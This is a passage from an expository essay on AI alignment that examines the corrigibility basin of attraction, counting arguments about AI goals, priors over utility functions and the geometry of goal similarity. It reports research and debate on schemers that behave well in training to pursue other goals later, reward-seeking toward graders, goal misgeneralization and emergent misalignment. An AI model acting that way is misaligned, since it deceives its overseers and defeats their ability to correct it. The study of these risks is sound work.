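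Christiano's argument starts from the successors that an AI system might build. An agent will generally want its successors to share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of what people want, the distortion persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences instead. Its picture of those preferences may be inaccurate, but even an inaccurate picture includes the overseer's wish for it to become more accurate. Errors should therefore shrink from one generation to the next, and a range of nearby starting points should lead to the same place. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

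Christiano expects the neighbourhood to be large because the knowledge an agent needs to stay in it is easy to get. He argues that an agent does not need a very accurate model of human preferences to predict that people want a machine to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the neighbourhood, so he says the task is to design agents whose likely errors are not of that kind. He also excludes agents that accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term values, since a slight divergence in values would turn such an agent into an adversary.

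How much of the space a "broad" basin holds depends on what must be true of a goal for correction to work. The table applies several possible conditions to uniform goals with a hundred dimensions and central targets.

| Correction succeeds if | Share of goals in the basin |
|---|---|
| Every dimension is inside a window 90% as wide as its range | 2.7×10⁻⁵ |
| The average error is at most 0.25 | 0.2% |
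| The average error is at most 0.3 | 81% |
| Three particular dimensions are inside windows half as wide as their ranges | 12.5% |
| Nothing in particular is required | 100% |

The top row describes a basin that most people would call broad, since it spans nine tenths of the space along every dimension. It is still a box, so ε^d applies to it. In the bottom row, suppose that each round of correction removes a tenth of every error. After 16 rounds, every goal in the cube is within 0.1 of the target on every dimension, however many dimensions there are. All goals therefore end up in the acceptable region, even though its volume is still 10⁻⁷⁰.

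Christiano's argument seems closest to the row with three particular dimensions. He claims that correction depends on a few traits, such as honesty and a willingness to be switched off, and that once an AI system has them, its other values can start almost anywhere. This differs from claiming that being roughly right about everything is enough. If he is right, the basin is extremely elongated, and its volume depends on how many traits correction requires. The main question is then whether that number really is small.

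### Objections to the corrigibility basin

One objection is that people can correct only the errors they can see. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, with only a lake to test it on. The builders can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but most of the difficulty comes from the differences between the lake and the storm, which lake testing can't reveal. The storm corresponds to the stage when an AI system has run large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. Desires it never had reason to act on may surface then, and it may drop habits that kept it well behaved once it examines them.

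Gillen adds that the usual fix makes things worse. Developers can train against any bad behaviour they notice until it disappears, without knowing whether they removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test. In geometric terms, the tests constrain only some dimensions, and training corrects the system only along those. After working through several models of how an advanced AI might function, Gillen concludes that this approach is nearly guaranteed to fail. He admits that such estimates are hard to make without bias, since anyone looking for possible flaws will find some far-fetched ones.

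In the replies to his essay, one commenter asked why there could be no middle period as hidden errors emerge, in which the AI system starts to notice a problem and reports it while it still wants to. Gillen granted that this could happen but thought most such changes would be quick, because by the time a mind notices that it does not endorse a habit, it has usually settled the matter. The commenter answered that people often take years to drop a habit they have stopped endorsing, and that loss of religious faith tends to come in stages. Gillen partly agreed. Another commenter, who had earlier been somewhat optimistic about the basin, now agreed that there isn't much of one but still expected real help from AI systems of roughly human level.

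Max Harms (2024), in *CAST*, defends a version of the basin but disagrees with Christiano about how to reach it. Harms expects an almost-corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible, because corrigibility is one of very few goals that do not lead an AI to resist having them changed. But Harms thinks corrigibility will not emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences, so developers would have to make it the system's only target. This would narrow the starting region considerably, even if every point inside it led to an acceptable outcome.

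A system could also leave the basin through one small exception. In a forum thread, a participant imagined an AI that keeps helping its supervisor except in the unlikely case that the supervisor tries to hurt someone else. That AI is no longer corrigible, even though the exception seems harmless and would probably never come up. The participant conceded that this argument relied on a made-up story about a humanlike machine, but said the original argument for the basin did too. Another view in the thread was that arguments of the form "this is a conjunction of a million things" are not automatically persuasive. That is a fair objection to applying ε^d to corrigibility uncritically, because the conditions may be far from independent. A single disposition, such as wanting to be corrected, might satisfy thousands of them at once.

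Even a perfectly corrigible system can only move towards what its overseers want. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that those wishes may be a distorted version of the overseers' true values. Overseers may overrate a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or try exotic experiences that damage them. The system and its overseers together form an agent with flawed preferences, so a good outcome requires a basin of attraction around human values as well as one around corrigibility. Dai notes that if human values had a broad basin, methods that try to teach an AI system those values directly would benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over them.

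A commenter guessed that the basin around human values is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, and that people would stay inside it if they were careful enough. By the product rule for ellipsoids, the thin dimensions would largely determine its volume. Another commenter asked whether the process has only one end point. People raised in a society shaped partly by an AI system might approve of each step towards a future that people today would find appalling, until nobody was left who wanted to correct it. Such a future would be stable, but the starting goals that lead there do not belong in the basin, because the definition requires the end point to be acceptable as well as stable. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. In 2022 he gave what he called a generous estimate that the equivalent of three full-time people were studying these questions in relation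 to AI.

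## Choosing the distribution over goals and counting the dimensions that matter

The volume of the acceptable region equals the probability of an acceptable goal only if the distribution over goals is uniform. In that case, the acceptable 4% of the sheet receives 4% of all goals. A process that nearly always produces goals close to human values would put almost every goal in that region, and one that never produces concern for conscious experience would put none there.

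A uniform distribution over goals is defined only after we choose a scale for each dimension, and that choice can change the share of acceptable goals by many powers of ten. People who don't state a distribution usually mean the uniform one, because it seems neutral when we don't know where goals come from.

### The same goals on two scales

Suppose one dimension measures how much weight a goal puts on novelty relative to its strongest concern, from 0.001 to 1, and weights between 0.5 and 0.7 are acceptable. On a linear scale, this window covers 20% of the range. An analyst who thinks in ratios might prefer a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is as long as the step from 0.1 to 1. The same window then covers only 4.9%. With ten such dimensions, the acceptable fraction is about 1 in 10 million if goals are uniform on the linear scale and 1 in 13 trillion if they are uniform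 on the logarithmic one. This difference comes entirely from the choice of distribution, since the same goals are possible and acceptable in both cases.

The logarithmic scale can also give a larger acceptable share than the linear one. If the right weight is small and the acceptable window runs from 0.005 to 0.02, the window covers 1.5% of the linear scale and 20% of the logarithmic one. With ten such dimensions, the acceptable fractions are about 6×10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

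A uniform distribution on the logarithmic scale is lopsided on the linear scale, with two-thirds of all goals below 0.1. Choosing between the scales therefore means deciding which goals are likely, which geometry alone doesn't determine.

A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. In the puzzle, you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then pick a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick it. If you pick the two end points at random, the chance is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles through it, the chance is 1/2. If you pick a random point inside the circle to be the chord's midpoint, the chance is 1/4. Each method chooses uniformly,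 but from a different set of possibilities. The post concludes that "random" means nothing without some knowledge of the selection process, and that this also applies to claims about the goals of future AI systems.

One commenter objected that some particular process will produce those systems and that, although we don't know which one, friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any process that nobody has given very specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. Nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that produces concern for people just as reliably.

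The commenter seems right about processes that scatter goals widely, but the example of legs shows that a selection process need not do so. The author conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less of it the less closely they match how training works.

### Uniform, normal and description-length distributions

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, goals near the centre are more likely than goals far away, so the acceptable fraction depends on whether human values are typical of the goals that the process produces. The table compares a uniform distribution from −3 to 3 with a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, using a margin of ±0.1 for both.

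| Position of human values | One dimension, uniform | One dimension, normal | Ten dimensions, uniform | Ten dimensions, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 8.0% | 1.7×10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0×10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.7×10⁻¹⁵ | 7×10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1.7×10⁻¹⁵ | 2×10⁻²⁰ |

The normal distribution gives a fraction of acceptable goals about 6,000 times larger than the uniform distribution does if human values are at the centre on all ten dimensions, and about 75,000 times smaller if they are two standard deviations out on all ten.

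A third kind of distribution uses no coordinates and gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. This is probably closest to what Yudkowsky and MIRI had in mind when they wrote about random goals. *Random utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, describes utility functions written as computer programs. The chance of drawing a function U is proportional to 2^(−K(U)), where K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies U.

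This weighting follows from a uniform distribution over program text. Suppose fair coin flips produce an endless string of bits, and a computer reads the string from the start until it has a complete program. Any particular K-bit program then comes up with probability 2^(−K), because the first K flips have to match it and the rest don't matter. The probability is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 8×10⁻³¹ for a 100-bit program.

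Under this distribution, the number of dimensions matters only to the extent that it lengthens the description. Specifying ten unrelated targets to one decimal digit each takes about 33 bits, which gives roughly the same one in ten billion chance as the phone number. But if one 15-bit rule generates all ten targets, the chance is at least 1 in 33,000. If MIRI's complexity thesis is right, no such short rule generates human preferences.

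Arbital suggests refinements such as handling programs that never stop, not putting almost all of the probability on extremely simple programs, and requiring that the function be feasible to optimise for. In the entry, "random" does not mean the goal of a randomly chosen agent that actually exists, or a function that gives every possible outcome its own random score between 0 and 1, which no agent could pursue. With these qualifications, the entry claims that the best world attainable under a random utility function is almost certainly "the moral equivalent of paperclips". Whether this applies to a trained AI system depends on whether training resembles the random writing of programs.

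### The reference machine

K also depends on the programming language, or more formally on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves the invariance theorem, which limits this dependence. For any two suitable machines, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. If a Python program can describe a goal in some number of bits, a program in another language, such as LISP, can describe it in that number plus a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

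But a constant added to K multiplies the probability. If changing the machine shortens the description of human values by 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, human values can become 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times more likely. In principle, somebody could design a machine with a full description of human values built in, which it prints when the program is the single bit 1. Human values would then get half of all the probability. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the constant that relates this machine to an ordinary one is about equal to the description's length.

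*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the outstanding problems in the field. It argues that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) finds that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can cause drastic misbehaviour in AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment by its simplicity. These results concern an agent's beliefs about its environment, not a distribution over goals, but they show that the constant can't always be ignored. Someone who says that friendly goals are rare among simple programs should say which language the programs are in, or argue that no reasonable language would change the conclusion.

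### Effective dimension

The distribution over goals affects how much each dimension matters, because goals may vary a lot on some dimensions and hardly at all on others. The *effective dimension* is the number of equally strict, independent dimensions that would give the same acceptable fraction.

Suppose a goal's positions on the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, centred on human values, with a standard deviation of 1/i on dimension i. A goal passes on a dimension if it falls within 0.1 of human values. The chance of passing on dimension i is then 2Φ(0.1i) − 1, where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. This chance is 8.0% for the first dimension, 15.9% for the second, 68% for the tenth and 99.7% for the thirtieth. The table shows the product of these chances alongside the product when every dimension has a standard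 deviation of 1.

| Dimensions | Every spread equal to 1 | Spread of 1/i on dimension i |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3×10⁻⁶ | 3.5×10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1.0×10⁻¹¹ | 2.1×10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 1.1×10⁻²² | 4.6×10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 1.3×10⁻¹¹⁰ | 3.9×10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1.6×10⁻¹⁰⁹⁹ | 3.9×10⁻⁶ |

With equal spreads, the fraction of acceptable goals keeps falling toward zero as dimensions are added. With shrinking spreads, it settles at about 4 in a million, and all the dimensions after the thirtieth together reduce it by less than 1%. A dimension with little spread barely reduces the fraction, because nearly every goal falls inside its window.

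A thousand dimensions with these spreads are therefore as hard to satisfy as about 4.9 dimensions with a spread of 1. This number is the logarithm of the fraction divided by the logarithm of the pass rate for one reference dimension. It should be reported with its reference, since the same fraction amounts to 5.4 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.1, or 18 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.5. The same calculation works for correlated dimensions. Two of the 4,063 airmen passed on nine body measurements, which is roughly what six independent measurements of the same average strictness would give, though an estimate based on two men is unreliable.

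Effective dimension also depends on the margin. If the margin shrinks from ±0.1 to ±0.05, the fraction in the example falls from 3.9×10⁻⁶ to 2.5×10⁻¹². The effective dimension, in units of the first dimension, rises from 4.9 to 8.3 because dimensions that had little effect at the looser margin start to matter. The rate at which the spreads shrink matters even more. If they shrink as 1/√i, the fraction at the ±0.1 margin still levels off as dimensions are added, but at about 10⁻⁵⁷.

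All of this assumes that the narrow distributions are centred on human values. The spread on the hundredth dimension is 0.01, so if human values are 0.2 away from the centre there, a goal has to be ten standard deviations out to reach the window. The probability of that is about 10⁻²³, so this one dimension would cut the overall fraction from 4×10⁻⁶ to about 3×10⁻²⁹. The same offset would barely change the pass rate on the first dimension, where the spread is 1. Low variation therefore helps only if the process is reliably right. An estimate of effective dimension based on how much AI systems differ from one another would miss an error that they all share.

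### When the dimensions arrive together

Independence is harder to defend for learned goals than for randomly generated ones, because training may give a system the concept of human values as a whole or not at all. Let q be the chance that it captures the whole concept, which makes its goal acceptable on every dimension. Otherwise, suppose its goal is drawn uniformly at random and has an independent chance ε of being acceptable on each of d dimensions. The acceptable fraction is then q + (1 − q)ε^d, which approaches q as d grows. With ε = 0.1 and q = 1%, the fraction is 10.9% for one dimension, 1.1% for three, and almost exactly 1% for ten or more.

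Testing one dimension at a time can't reveal q. On each dimension, 10.9% of goals pass, so multiplying ten pass rates would put the share that pass on all ten at 2×10⁻¹⁰, about 40 million times too low. Joint tests are much more informative. Under this model, about half of the goals that pass on two particular dimensions have the whole concept, as do 99% of those that pass on four.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has given a reason to expect something like this. In the usual examples of fragile value, a person writes down what matters and forgets boredom or consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces makes imperfect ones, but they have nostrils and usually look very much like faces. Grace expects that a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios would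 also come much closer than a written description. Grace also suspects that a hundred people working on the written description for a hundred years would do far better than a writer who spends an hour imagining how it might go wrong.

Grace claims that learning leaves small errors everywhere instead of large errors in a few places. If so, small improvements in accuracy can greatly increase the share of acceptable goals. With 1,000 independent dimensions and a margin of ±0.1, the acceptable share is 6×10⁻²¹ when the typical error on each dimension is 0.05, 42% when it is 0.03, and 99.9% when it is 0.02.

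A commenter replied that "distance" isn't defined in advance. Two goals that people consider nearly identical may be far apart in a neural network's representation, and two that are close together there may differ disastrously from a human point of view. Another participant answered that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar. The first commenter countered that it learns similarities that help it predict, and that nobody can check whether these match the human ones. Given rich enough data, they expected networks to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but they did not expect the same for values, partly because people agree about trees and disagree even about what values are.

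This is the same problem as with linear and logarithmic scales, except that one of the scales is now the network's representation. Suppose a learned goal has a typical error of 0.03 on all 1,000 dimensions as the network measures them, but ten of those dimensions are stretched tenfold on the human scale. The error on those ten is then 0.3, and the acceptable fraction drops from 42% to about 6 in 10 million. Grace's argument works if the stretching is mild, which is an empirical question.

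Errors can also occur together. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after further training in one narrow area, such as writing insecure computer code. The researchers tried 29 learning schedules on one combination of model and training topic, and none improved the model's broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well or better.

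*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a toy experiment that suggests one way training on one value dimension could move others. A simple system was rewarded only for the quality of its actions, but an unrelated trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Real training data has many such correlations, so a push on one value dimension will often move several others.

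A system can also acquire a coherent wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained game-playing agents in environments where a proxy goal often led to the same behaviour as the true one. The agents did well on levels where the two goals led to the same behaviour. On levels where they didn't, success at the proxy rose as success at the true goal fell, although the researchers never used the proxy in training. Which goal the agents learned depended on the mix of levels in training.

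A third term allows for this. If training produces the proxy with probability r, and the proxy is unacceptable, the acceptable fraction is q + (1 − q − r)ε^d. For large d, this is still approximately q. A fraction of 30% would then mean that training finds the right concept 30% of the time, however many dimensions there are.

### Belrose and Pope's objection

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the sharpest criticism of using counts in this way. It responds to an argument, described in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well during training to protect some other goal. The argument is that a great many goals could motivate a schemer, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, so schemers outnumber the rest.

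Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about addition. In an experiment by other researchers, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions give random answers for the other pairs. Only about 1 in 10 to the power 185 million gets at least half of the other pairs right. If counting functions predicted what networks learn, the network would have memorised the examples without learning to add, but it generalised.

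Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Applied to the angles at which a falling die might come to rest, it wrongly predicts that dice often balance on a corner. Belrose and Pope also reject the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to whatever is fundamental in the explanation. They argue that an AI system's goals aren't fundamental, because talk of goals is just a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

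The objection applies only to the uniform distribution over functions. Several people argued in reply that careful versions of the argument never used that distribution. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that counting strings of program text favours simplicity, because a shorter program leaves more of the string's bits free to take any value. A uniform distribution over these strings doesn't predict memorisation. Storing 992 sums takes at least 14,000 bits, so if a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, the programs that store the sums in a table have a combined weight less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times that of the addition program.

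Zack Davis, who reviewed the essay, asked what counting adds if simplicity supplies the weights. The fact that most lottery tickets lose means that yours will probably lose only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess at its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Davis thought that training should favour simple goals, but granted that the simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the one people want. Another participant answered that the desired goals have a tiny share under every reasonable weighting. Davis replied that the same reasoning would rule out image classifiers and chatbots, which work.

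Byrnes suggested a reason why goals might differ from addition. A program that is wrong about addition makes mistakes on the training examples, but a sufficiently capable system with any goal could give the right answers during training in order to pursue that goal later. Training would then rule out most of the wrong functions without ruling out any wrong goals, so the distribution over goals would stay the same. Byrnes did not think that simple game-playing agents could do this, and doubted that it was a good way to think about current language models. Davis had cited one such agent, which learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem.

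Carlsmith defended a looser use of counts. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to put a substantial probability on Chinese food, and strange to be confident that he ate something else. But if we learn that he loves Mexican food, we should quickly change our minds. On this view, the acceptable fraction is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about training, and evidence about training can easily overwhelm it. This seems to me the most that a uniform distribution can support.

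### How often training reaches a particular solution

A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Developers start from random weights and use gradient descent, which adjusts them in many small steps to reduce errors on the training data. They choose the distribution of these starting weights, so it is well defined, and people on both sides of the dispute accepted that a count over weights would be meaningful. That count can differ enormously from a count over functions, because simple functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than complicated ones do.

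Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would give a network with almost the same outputs as Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. The chance was about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. This understates the chance of drawing some good network, because it covers only near-copies of one network and many others would have been just as good. Scherlis and Belrose also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. Even so, training did produce this network, so training can reach a network that random sampling from the starting distribution would almost never find.

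The same work also applies effective dimension to weights. Near a trained network, the volume of weight settings whose error is within c of the minimum shrinks roughly as c^λ. If all N weights matter, λ is N/2, because error grows with the square of a small change, so each weight can vary by an amount proportional to √c. If some combinations of weights can change freely, λ is smaller. Scherlis and Belrose found λ close to N/2 for Pythia, using a strict measure based on the network's outputs. Earlier work that measured training error instead found smaller values.

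Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested directly whether training behaves like a random draw. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the possible networks fit all the training examples and reach a given accuracy on new ones. The table shows the results for their basic network on handwritten digits, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

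| Training examples | Accuracy of a typical network that fits them | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With 30 examples, counting networks would badly mispredict what training produces. With 600, the prediction is closer, and the gap also narrowed in most of the researchers' other comparisons. The classifiers are tiny, and the researchers say they were not trying to model large-scale training. If the pattern carries over to goals, counts will be least reliable where training data constrains the goal least, which is where people most want to use them.

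*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) examines why small datasets don't produce better networks. Some networks that fit a small dataset generalise well, but they occupy much less volume than the poor ones, so training rarely finds them. Adding data shrinks the volume of nearly all solutions, but it shrinks the poor ones faster, until the good ones are relatively large. The acceptable fraction therefore depends on the training data as well as the target, because adding data changes the distribution.

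But more training could also make an unintended goal more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a system trained on rewards for its results will tend to learn to please whatever grades it, since doing so earns a high reward under almost any grading rule. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. If the hypothesis is right, the later versions should be more sensitive to what they believe about their grader. They cite earlier work on the same run, in which the model reasoned about its grader more as training went on.

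## Measuring agreement by direction

On the two-dimensional sheet, human values are at 0.6 on novelty and 0.7 on conscious experience, and a box with a margin of 0.1 excludes a goal at 0.3 and 0.35. But if the coordinates are weights, an agent with human values scores an outcome by adding 0.6 times its novelty to 0.7 times its conscious experience. The excluded goal has half of each weight, so it halves the score of every outcome and leaves their order unchanged. An agent with that goal therefore makes the same choices as one with human values. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes an agent's choices.

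When goals are weighted sums, only the ratios between the weights matter, and those ratios determine the direction of the goal vector. The cosine similarity of two goals is the sum of the products of their matching weights, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The excluded goal has a cosine similarity of 1 with human values.

Some differences in direction don't matter either. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares the goals of learning agents by angle, after removing any part of each vector that no choice can affect. An angle of zero then means that the two goals rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. In the paper's smallest example, an agent faces two situations with two actions in each. Its goal is a list of four numbers, but its behaviour can vary in only two independent ways, so only two dimensions count.

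### Why random directions are nearly at right angles

Suppose a goal is equally likely to point in any direction, so it is as likely to count against something as in its favour. We can rotate the axes so that the first one points along human values, because rotation doesn't change angles. The cosine similarity between a random goal and human values is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. That coordinate is as likely to be x as −x, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine similarity is therefore 1/√d.

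At d = 3, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.58, and the angles between random goals and human values vary widely. At d = 100 it is 0.1, and about two-thirds of random goals are between 84 and 96 degrees from human values. At d = 10,000, about two-thirds are within 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

*Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* (2023) simulated 1,000 pairs of random vectors in 100 dimensions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.0004. Random pairs in two dimensions also average zero, so the average alone proves little. Adding dimensions narrows the spread around that average.

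This narrowing is a case of concentration of measure. Keith Ball's lectures give the general result. If a set of points covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1, at most a fraction e^(−dε²/2) of the surface lies farther than ε from that set (here ε is a distance, not a tolerance). For ε = 0.3, this bound is 1.1% at d = 100 and 3×10⁻²⁰ at d = 1,000. In three dimensions it is 87%, too weak to be useful, which is partly why the effect seems so strange.

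Ball also gives a version for any score on the sphere that never changes by more than the distance moved. Such a score lies within ε of its median on all but a fraction 2e^(−dε²/2) of the surface. Cosine similarity to human values is one example, with a median of 0. Replacing it with another measure of agreement that meets the same condition won't spread random goals out. At d = 1,000, at least 98.6% of them would still score within 0.1 of the median.

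### The share of directions within a given angle

The same geometry bounds the share of random goals whose cosine similarity to human values is at least c. These goals form a cap on the sphere, centred on human values. The cone joining this cap to the sphere's centre holds the same share of the solid ball's volume as the cap holds of the sphere's surface. For c up to about 0.71, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − c²), so its share is at most (1 − c²)^(d/2). Since 1 − c² is never larger than e^(−c²), the share is also at most exp(−dc²/2), the form people usually quote.

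The sharper bound is proved only for c up to 0.71, and it fails when c is very close to 1. In three dimensions with c = 0.99, it gives 0.28%, but the true share is 0.5%. The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* gives the bound ½(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2), which holds at every angle up to 90 degrees. The chapter also gives upper and lower estimates tight enough to fill in most of this table.

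| Cosine similarity of at least | Angle of at most | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 45% | 38% | 16% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 5.9% | 5×10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 0.9 | 26° | 5% | 8×10⁻⁵ | 9×10⁻³⁸ | 8×10⁻³⁶³ |

In three dimensions, a quarter of random goals have a cosine similarity above c = 0.5. In a hundred dimensions, about 1 in 20 million do. For a hundred dimensions, the usual bound, exp(−dc²/2), gives 4×10⁻⁶, which is about 70 times too high, while the sharper one gives 6×10⁻⁷. The gap between the bounds widens with d and c. At d = 1,000 and c = 0.5, the usual bound is too high by a factor of about 5 billion. It can therefore show that a share is small, but it is unsuitable for estimating how small.

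When there are many dimensions, each added one multiplies the share by about √(1 − c²), where c is the minimum cosine similarity. That factor is 0.87 for c = 0.5 and 0.44 for c = 0.9, so the share shrinks about as fast as it would if every dimension had to fall within 87% or 44% of its range. With enough dimensions, a minimum of 0.9 is stricter than requiring every dimension to fall within half of its range.

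The shares also determine how many candidate goals a developer would need on a fixed list. To guarantee that at least one candidate is within 60 degrees of human values, whatever direction those values point, the candidates' caps must together cover the whole sphere. At d = 100, that takes at least 20 million candidates.

### What an angle costs

Suppose an agent can move the world a limited distance from its present state, equally easily in any direction, so that the feasible outcomes form a ball. An agent with linear values moves the world as far as it can along its own goal vector. If that vector has cosine similarity c with human values, the agent achieves a share c of the best possible improvement by human values. A goal with c = 0.9 achieves 90% of that improvement, and one with c = 0.5 achieves half. In a hundred dimensions, a random goal achieves none of it on average, and about two-thirds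 of random goals achieve between −10% and 10%.

In this model, an error of 10 degrees reduces the value by only 1.5%, and an error of 26 degrees reduces it by a tenth.

The essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015) applies the same geometry to statistics. If two measurements correlate at 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on the first is, on average, two above on the second. This gap grows in proportion to how extreme the first measurement is. Likewise, a more powerful agent with an imperfect goal loses the same share of the achievable value as a weaker one, but a larger amount. The essay calls the cosine "R-square", but the cosine equals the correlation, which must be squared to get the share of variance that the two measurements have in common, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variance.

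Cosine similarity also depends on the units. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives an example in which people value 2a + b and an agent values a + 2b, where a and b are amounts of two things people care about. The cosine similarity is 0.8. Measuring a in units ten times as large changes the weights to 20 and 1 for people and 10 and 2 for the agent, which raises the similarity to 0.99 although neither goal has changed. The right units are the ones in which the feasible outcomes form a ball, so working out how much value is lost at a given angle requires knowing the feasible outcomes as well as the goals.

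The ball model also assumes that human values simply add up, with no interaction between them. Suppose people have ten equally weighted concerns and an agent shares nine of them. The cosine similarity is √0.9, or about 0.95, so under the model the agent keeps 95% of the value. Yudkowsky judged that the mind without boredom would keep almost none. If he is right, cosine similarity is a poor measure of how good a goal is, because it ignores the interaction between values that his example depends on.

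### A fixed budget

When the possible outcomes form a ball, a slightly different goal leads to a slightly different outcome, because a ball has no corners. The set of ways to divide a fixed budget among several goods does have corners, so if each dollar spent on a good is worth the same as the last, an agent's best plan is to spend everything on the good with the highest weight.

Suppose people value a dollar of medicine at 10, a dollar of food at 9 and a dollar of fireworks at 2. The table compares three agents that have the same budget. (Real people would want some food as well as medicine, but linear values leave that out.)

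| Goal | Weights on medicine, food, fireworks | Cosine similarity to human values | Buys | Share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the top two | 9, 10, 2 | 0.99 | Food | 90% |
| Overrates fireworks | 8, 8, 9 | 0.86 | Fireworks | 20% |
| Cares only about medicine | 10, 0, 0 | 0.74 | Medicine | 100% |

The agent with the least similar goal gets the best possible result, while the agent whose goal has a similarity of 0.86 picks the worst possible way to spend the money. If the feasible outcomes had formed a ball, the three agents would have kept 99%, 86% and 74%.

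Most of this comes from the part of each goal that no choice can affect, which Karwowski and colleagues remove first. The agent has to spend the whole budget, so adding the same amount to all three weights adds a constant to every plan's score and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Subtracting each goal's average weight removes that part. Human values become 3, 2 and −5, and the goal that overrates fireworks becomes −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67. Their cosine similarity is now −0.99, so the two goals looked similar only because both put positive weight on everything.

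Even the corrected angle doesn't determine how well an agent does. After the same subtraction, the first agent is at 0.97 and the medicine enthusiast at 0.60, yet the enthusiast does better. Karwowski and colleagues show why in their own setting, where the feasible behaviours form a solid with flat faces and corners. As a goal turns away from the true one, the best corner for it stays the same until the angle passes a critical value, and then the agent's behaviour jumps to a different corner. At full optimization, the agent loses nothing while its goal is within the critical angle, but it can lose a lot just beyond it.

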